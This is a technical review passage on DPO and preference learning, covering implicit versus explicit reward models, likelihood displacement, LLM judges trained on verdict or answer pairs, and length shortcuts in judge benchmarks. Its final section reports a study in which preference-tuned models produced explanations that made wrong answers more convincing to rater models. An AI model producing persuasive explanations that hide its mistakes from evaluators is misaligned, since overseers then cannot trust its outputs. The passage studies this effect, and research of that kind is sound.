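*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports low ranking accuracies for likelihoods, but implicit rewards can rank the same pairs more accurately. Suppose the worse answer's log-probability is 50 higher than the better answer's under the reference model, and DPO narrows the gap to 30. The likelihoods still rank the pair wrongly, but with $\beta=0.1$ the better answer's implicit reward is now 2 higher than the worse one's, because an implicit reward measures only how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model's.

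Implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than explicit reward models on data that differs from the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but in five settings with different test data, the implicit rewards were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

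*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), by Razin and a partly different team, attributes this gap to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on surface cues such as wording. An implicit reward is a sum over the particular tokens in an answer, whereas an explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden state that summarizes the whole text. The implicit reward therefore generalizes less well when a new answer expresses the same content in other words. This weakness can occur without displacement, since an implicit reward can depend on wording even if every preferred answer has become more likely.

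Bad labels can also make a DPO-trained model rank answers poorly. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained small models with DPO on pairs from LLMBar, the benchmark where the worse answer looks better. When a judge labeled the pairs, only 53% of the labels were right, and the trained model's accuracy on 80 held-out pairs was 46.3%. With human labels, its accuracy was 82.5%.

A high score can be misleading too. With human labels from RewardBench 2, another benchmark for judges, the trained models scored about 96% on held-out pairs. But a classifier that used only the lengths of the answers also scored 96% on that benchmark, so the models may have learned little more than to choose answers by length.

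### Likelihood compared with the model's own verdict

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether a model's likelihoods or its verdicts better predict when its answers are right. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions about science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Phalod computed the log-probability of each option, without having the model write an answer, and converted these scores into probabilities that sum to one over the options. The most probable option was the model's answer, and its probability was the confidence. One version used each option's average log-probability per token and another used the sum. For the verdict, the same model judged whether the answer chosen by the average was true or false.

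The table shows the AUROC of each kind of confidence:

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: verdict | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
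| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

Verdicts worked best on ARC in the three strongest cases, but on TruthfulQA the summed log-probability beat them in every model. TinyLlama's verdicts on TruthfulQA were worse than chance, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The wording of the judging prompt also mattered. Asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer, instead of asking plainly whether it was correct, raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

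The choice between an average and a sum made a large difference, although both use the same token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, it moved AUROC from 0.555 to 0.753. Researchers who compared likelihood scores before and after DPO could therefore get different results from the same two models, depending on how they handled length. Part of the difference may come from the answers, because the sum and the average sometimes select different options and Phalod tested each score on the answers it selected. The verdicts covered only the answers selected by the average, so they are less directly comparable with the sum.

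A developer might use these scores to decide which questions a model should answer and which it should leave to someone else. If at most 10% of its answers could be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46.3% of the ARC questions using its verdicts, 33.4% using summed log-probabilities and 0.9% using averaged log-probabilities. Under the same limit on TruthfulQA, it could answer 11.8% of the questions using the sum and less than 1% using either its verdicts or the average.

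The comparison within the Qwen family is the most relevant to displacement. The average log-probability was almost useless on ARC for both the smaller and the larger model, while the verdicts improved from 0.765 to 0.886 with size. So verdicts can improve without likelihoods becoming a better guide to correctness. However, Phalod did not compare any model before and after preference tuning, so the study doesn't show how displacement affects either score.

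A multiple-choice test could easily miss displacement anyway, because it ignores probability that moves to answers it doesn't list. Suppose it lists only A and B from the three-answer example. Dividing A's probability by the total for A and B gives 0.67 before training and 0.97 afterwards, so the model seems much surer of A although it now writes A half as often.

### Judges trained on pairs of verdicts

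*FairJudge* trains a judge with DPO on pairs of judgments designed to reduce bias. Its developers took records from an earlier judge's training data and changed features that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers. In each pair, the preferred judgment follows the criteria despite these changes, while the dispreferred one shows a bias.

Many recipes for training judges add an SFT term to counter displacement. The term can also protect the output format, which matters because a program has to find the verdict in the judge's output. Even a shift towards sensible text would make the judge less useful if the text had no clear verdict.

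*FairJudge* ran SFT before DPO instead. One equation in the paper adds the two losses, but the text describes them as successive stages. The summarization experiment by Rafailov and colleagues showed that an earlier SFT stage doesn't keep the likelihood of preferred responses from falling once DPO begins.

The final training stage in *FairJudge* was GRPO, which rewarded the judge for giving consistent verdicts whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference for versions trained without one of the stages. The PandaLM labels come from people.

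| Training | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 69.63 | 73.84 | 66.35 |
| DPO and GRPO | 74.07 | 76.32 | 68.62 |
| SFT and GRPO | 75.70 | 77.58 | 68.15 |
| SFT and DPO | 74.50 | 76.78 | 68.85 |
| All three | 76.83 | 78.82 | 71.50 |

Including DPO raised agreement by 1.1, 1.2 and 3.4 points, so training on verdict pairs did not damage this judge overall. However, GRPO came afterwards and might have repaired some harm. The comparison doesn't include a version trained with SFT alone, which would show what DPO did by itself.

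These results also don't show whether an SFT term helps, because leaving out SFT removed the training stage in which the judge learned the criteria and the output format. *FairJudge* does not report how the likelihood of its judgments changed either. To settle the question, one would train a judge twice on the same verdict pairs, with and without the SFT term, and record the log-probabilities of the critique and the verdict separately.

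### Judges trained on pairs of answers

DPO can also affect a model's judging even when its training data contains no verdicts. In *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), Together AI trained two large open models on 5,407 pairs of ordinary answers from RewardBench 2 and then used them as judges. Together AI sells fine-tuning services, so it benefits from a good result.

The test had 297 questions. For each question, the judge compared a human-preferred answer with a rejected one twice, once in each order, and the result could be a tie. Its score was the share of questions on which it chose the preferred answer. After DPO, gpt-oss 120B rose from 57.91% to 62.63% (14 more questions), while Qwen3 235B fell from 62.63% to 61.28% (4 fewer). GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 61.62%, only three questions behind the DPO-trained gpt-oss.

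The gain for gpt-oss may not mean that it became better at recognizing good answers. Before training it had 68 ties and 57 wrong choices, and Together AI attributes the ties to the judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers. A judge that became less sensitive to order would score higher even if its underlying preferences stayed the same. If the pairs followed the length pattern that Mukherjee and Sitaram found in RewardBench 2, DPO could also have taught the model to favour answers of a certain length, which would have helped on test questions from the same source.

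Together AI's training curves for gpt-oss show the loss falling and reward accuracy rising, which can both happen with or without displacement. One judge in the experiment improved after DPO on answers and another got slightly worse, but we therefore can't relate either change to the likelihood of the preferred answers.

### A fine-tuned judge that got worse

In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram reported that fine-tuning all the parameters of Mistral-Small-24B lowered its accuracy as a judge from 0.700 to 0.659. They trained it on 3,349 human labels indicating which of two answers was better, but they may not have used a preference loss. They describe a "verdict-format objective", which suggests ordinary supervised training on the correct verdict, and mention DPO only for the small models described above. If the training was supervised, likelihood displacement should not have occurred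 on the training data as a whole.

The lower average comes mostly from one part of the test:

| Test set | Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 225 | 0.787 | 0.818 |
| JudgeBench | 93 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PKU safety data | 225 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| All items, including 47 from LLMBar | 590 | 0.700 | 0.659 |
| All items except the safety data | 365 | 0.690 | 0.715 |

On the safety data, the judge got about 33 more items wrong after training than before. Without those items, its accuracy rose. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the training settings and say that a better recipe might avoid the drop. The judge mainly learned the output format. Before training, 0.3% of its outputs contained a verdict in the expected form, and afterwards all of them did.

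They also trained a 41-parameter classifier to read the verdict from the unchanged original model's internal activations. Using the same human labels, it reached 0.753 overall and 0.707 on the safety data. This fits their finding that a judge's activations can hold information missing from its verdicts. As with consistency fine-tuning, the fall in accuracy probably came from training that involved no preference loss.

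### Separate judges and convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a generator's training affects how well separate judges can assess its answers. They took versions of Tulu 3.1-8B and OLMo 2-7B from several stages of training, had them answer questions and explain their reasoning, and checked whether the explanations helped other models tell right answers from wrong ones.

Three smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted as raters. Each rater first judged an answer without its explanation, after up to 256 tokens of its own reasoning. It then judged the same answer with the explanation, replying directly with Yes or No. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. The measure, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four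 groups. A rater that accepted every answer would score 0.5, however often the generator was right.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the results for Tulu were as follows:

| Answer | Rater's verdict without the explanation | Accuracy with it, after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Correct | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
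| Correct | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Average ($v_{\text{bal}}$) | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 therefore concerns only wrong answers that had already fooled the rater. The overall measure fell much less, and on the other three benchmarks it rose after DPO in both models, for example from 0.719 to 0.773 for OLMo on MATH500.

Across both models and all four benchmarks, the raters became more likely to say Yes. In all eight cases, their accuracy fell on wrong answers that they had rejected on their own and rose on correct answers that they had wrongly rejected. This is much like a shift in a validator's scores across a fixed threshold. More persuasive explanations help when the answer is right and hurt when it is wrong, so $v_{\text{bal}}$ rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

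Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes all explanations more fluent, which removes clues that would have revealed the mistakes. Another of their experiments, in which Tulu rewrote existing explanations in a more professional style while keeping the answers the same, supports this. On GSM8K, the raters' accuracy on the wrong answers they had accepted fell by 0.186 for Llama 3.1-8B's answers, 0.075 for Tulu's and 0.082 for OLMo's. Changes in style alone can thus lower accuracy about as much as DPO did, without changing the likelihood the generator assigns to any answer. The effect was smaller and less consistent on other benchmarks.

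The fall may also partly reflect which mistakes remained after DPO. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% after SFT to 82.2% after DPO, so the two columns contain different wrong answers. For example, half of the original mistakes might be obvious, with raters catching 95% of them, and half subtle, with raters catching 50%. If DPO corrected all the obvious ones, the share that raters catch would fall from 72.5% to 50%, even if no explanation became more convincing. Dividing answers by the rater's first verdict reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because answers within a group still differ in difficulty. Rising accuracy doesn't always have this effect, since Tulu's accuracy also doubled between the base model and SFT, while the raters' accuracy in the same group rose slightly, from 0.703 to 0.717.

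The exact size of the fall is uncertain too. The study used 200 questions per benchmark, and after DPO fewer than a fifth of Tulu's answers were wrong. Different tables also give three different GSM8K scores for what seems to be the same final version of Tulu. In the group with the large fall, these scores are 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424. The highest and lowest differ by twice the fall after DPO, so the pattern across benchmarks is better evidence than any single number.

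It is also unclear how well the model raters represent people. In a study with 19 students and 40 competition problems, explanations lowered the students' accuracy from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students and the model raters agreed moderately when both saw the explanation, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

After DPO, a judge used as a filter may let through fewer wrong answers in total, even if it misses a larger share of them. If the wrong answers on GSM8K were split evenly between the two groups at both stages, about 7.0% of all Tulu's answers would have been wrong but accepted before DPO, and about 5.1% afterwards.

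Displacement is one possible cause of the change in Tulu's explanations, but Zhu and colleagues measured only accuracy and the raters' verdicts, not the likelihood of preferred responses before and after DPO. Since both versions of the model are open, other researchers could score the same preferred responses with each. They could also compare the explanations only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that the mistakes would be closer in difficulty. If raters missed more errors after DPO on those questions, but the preferred responses had not become less likely, displacement would not be the cause.
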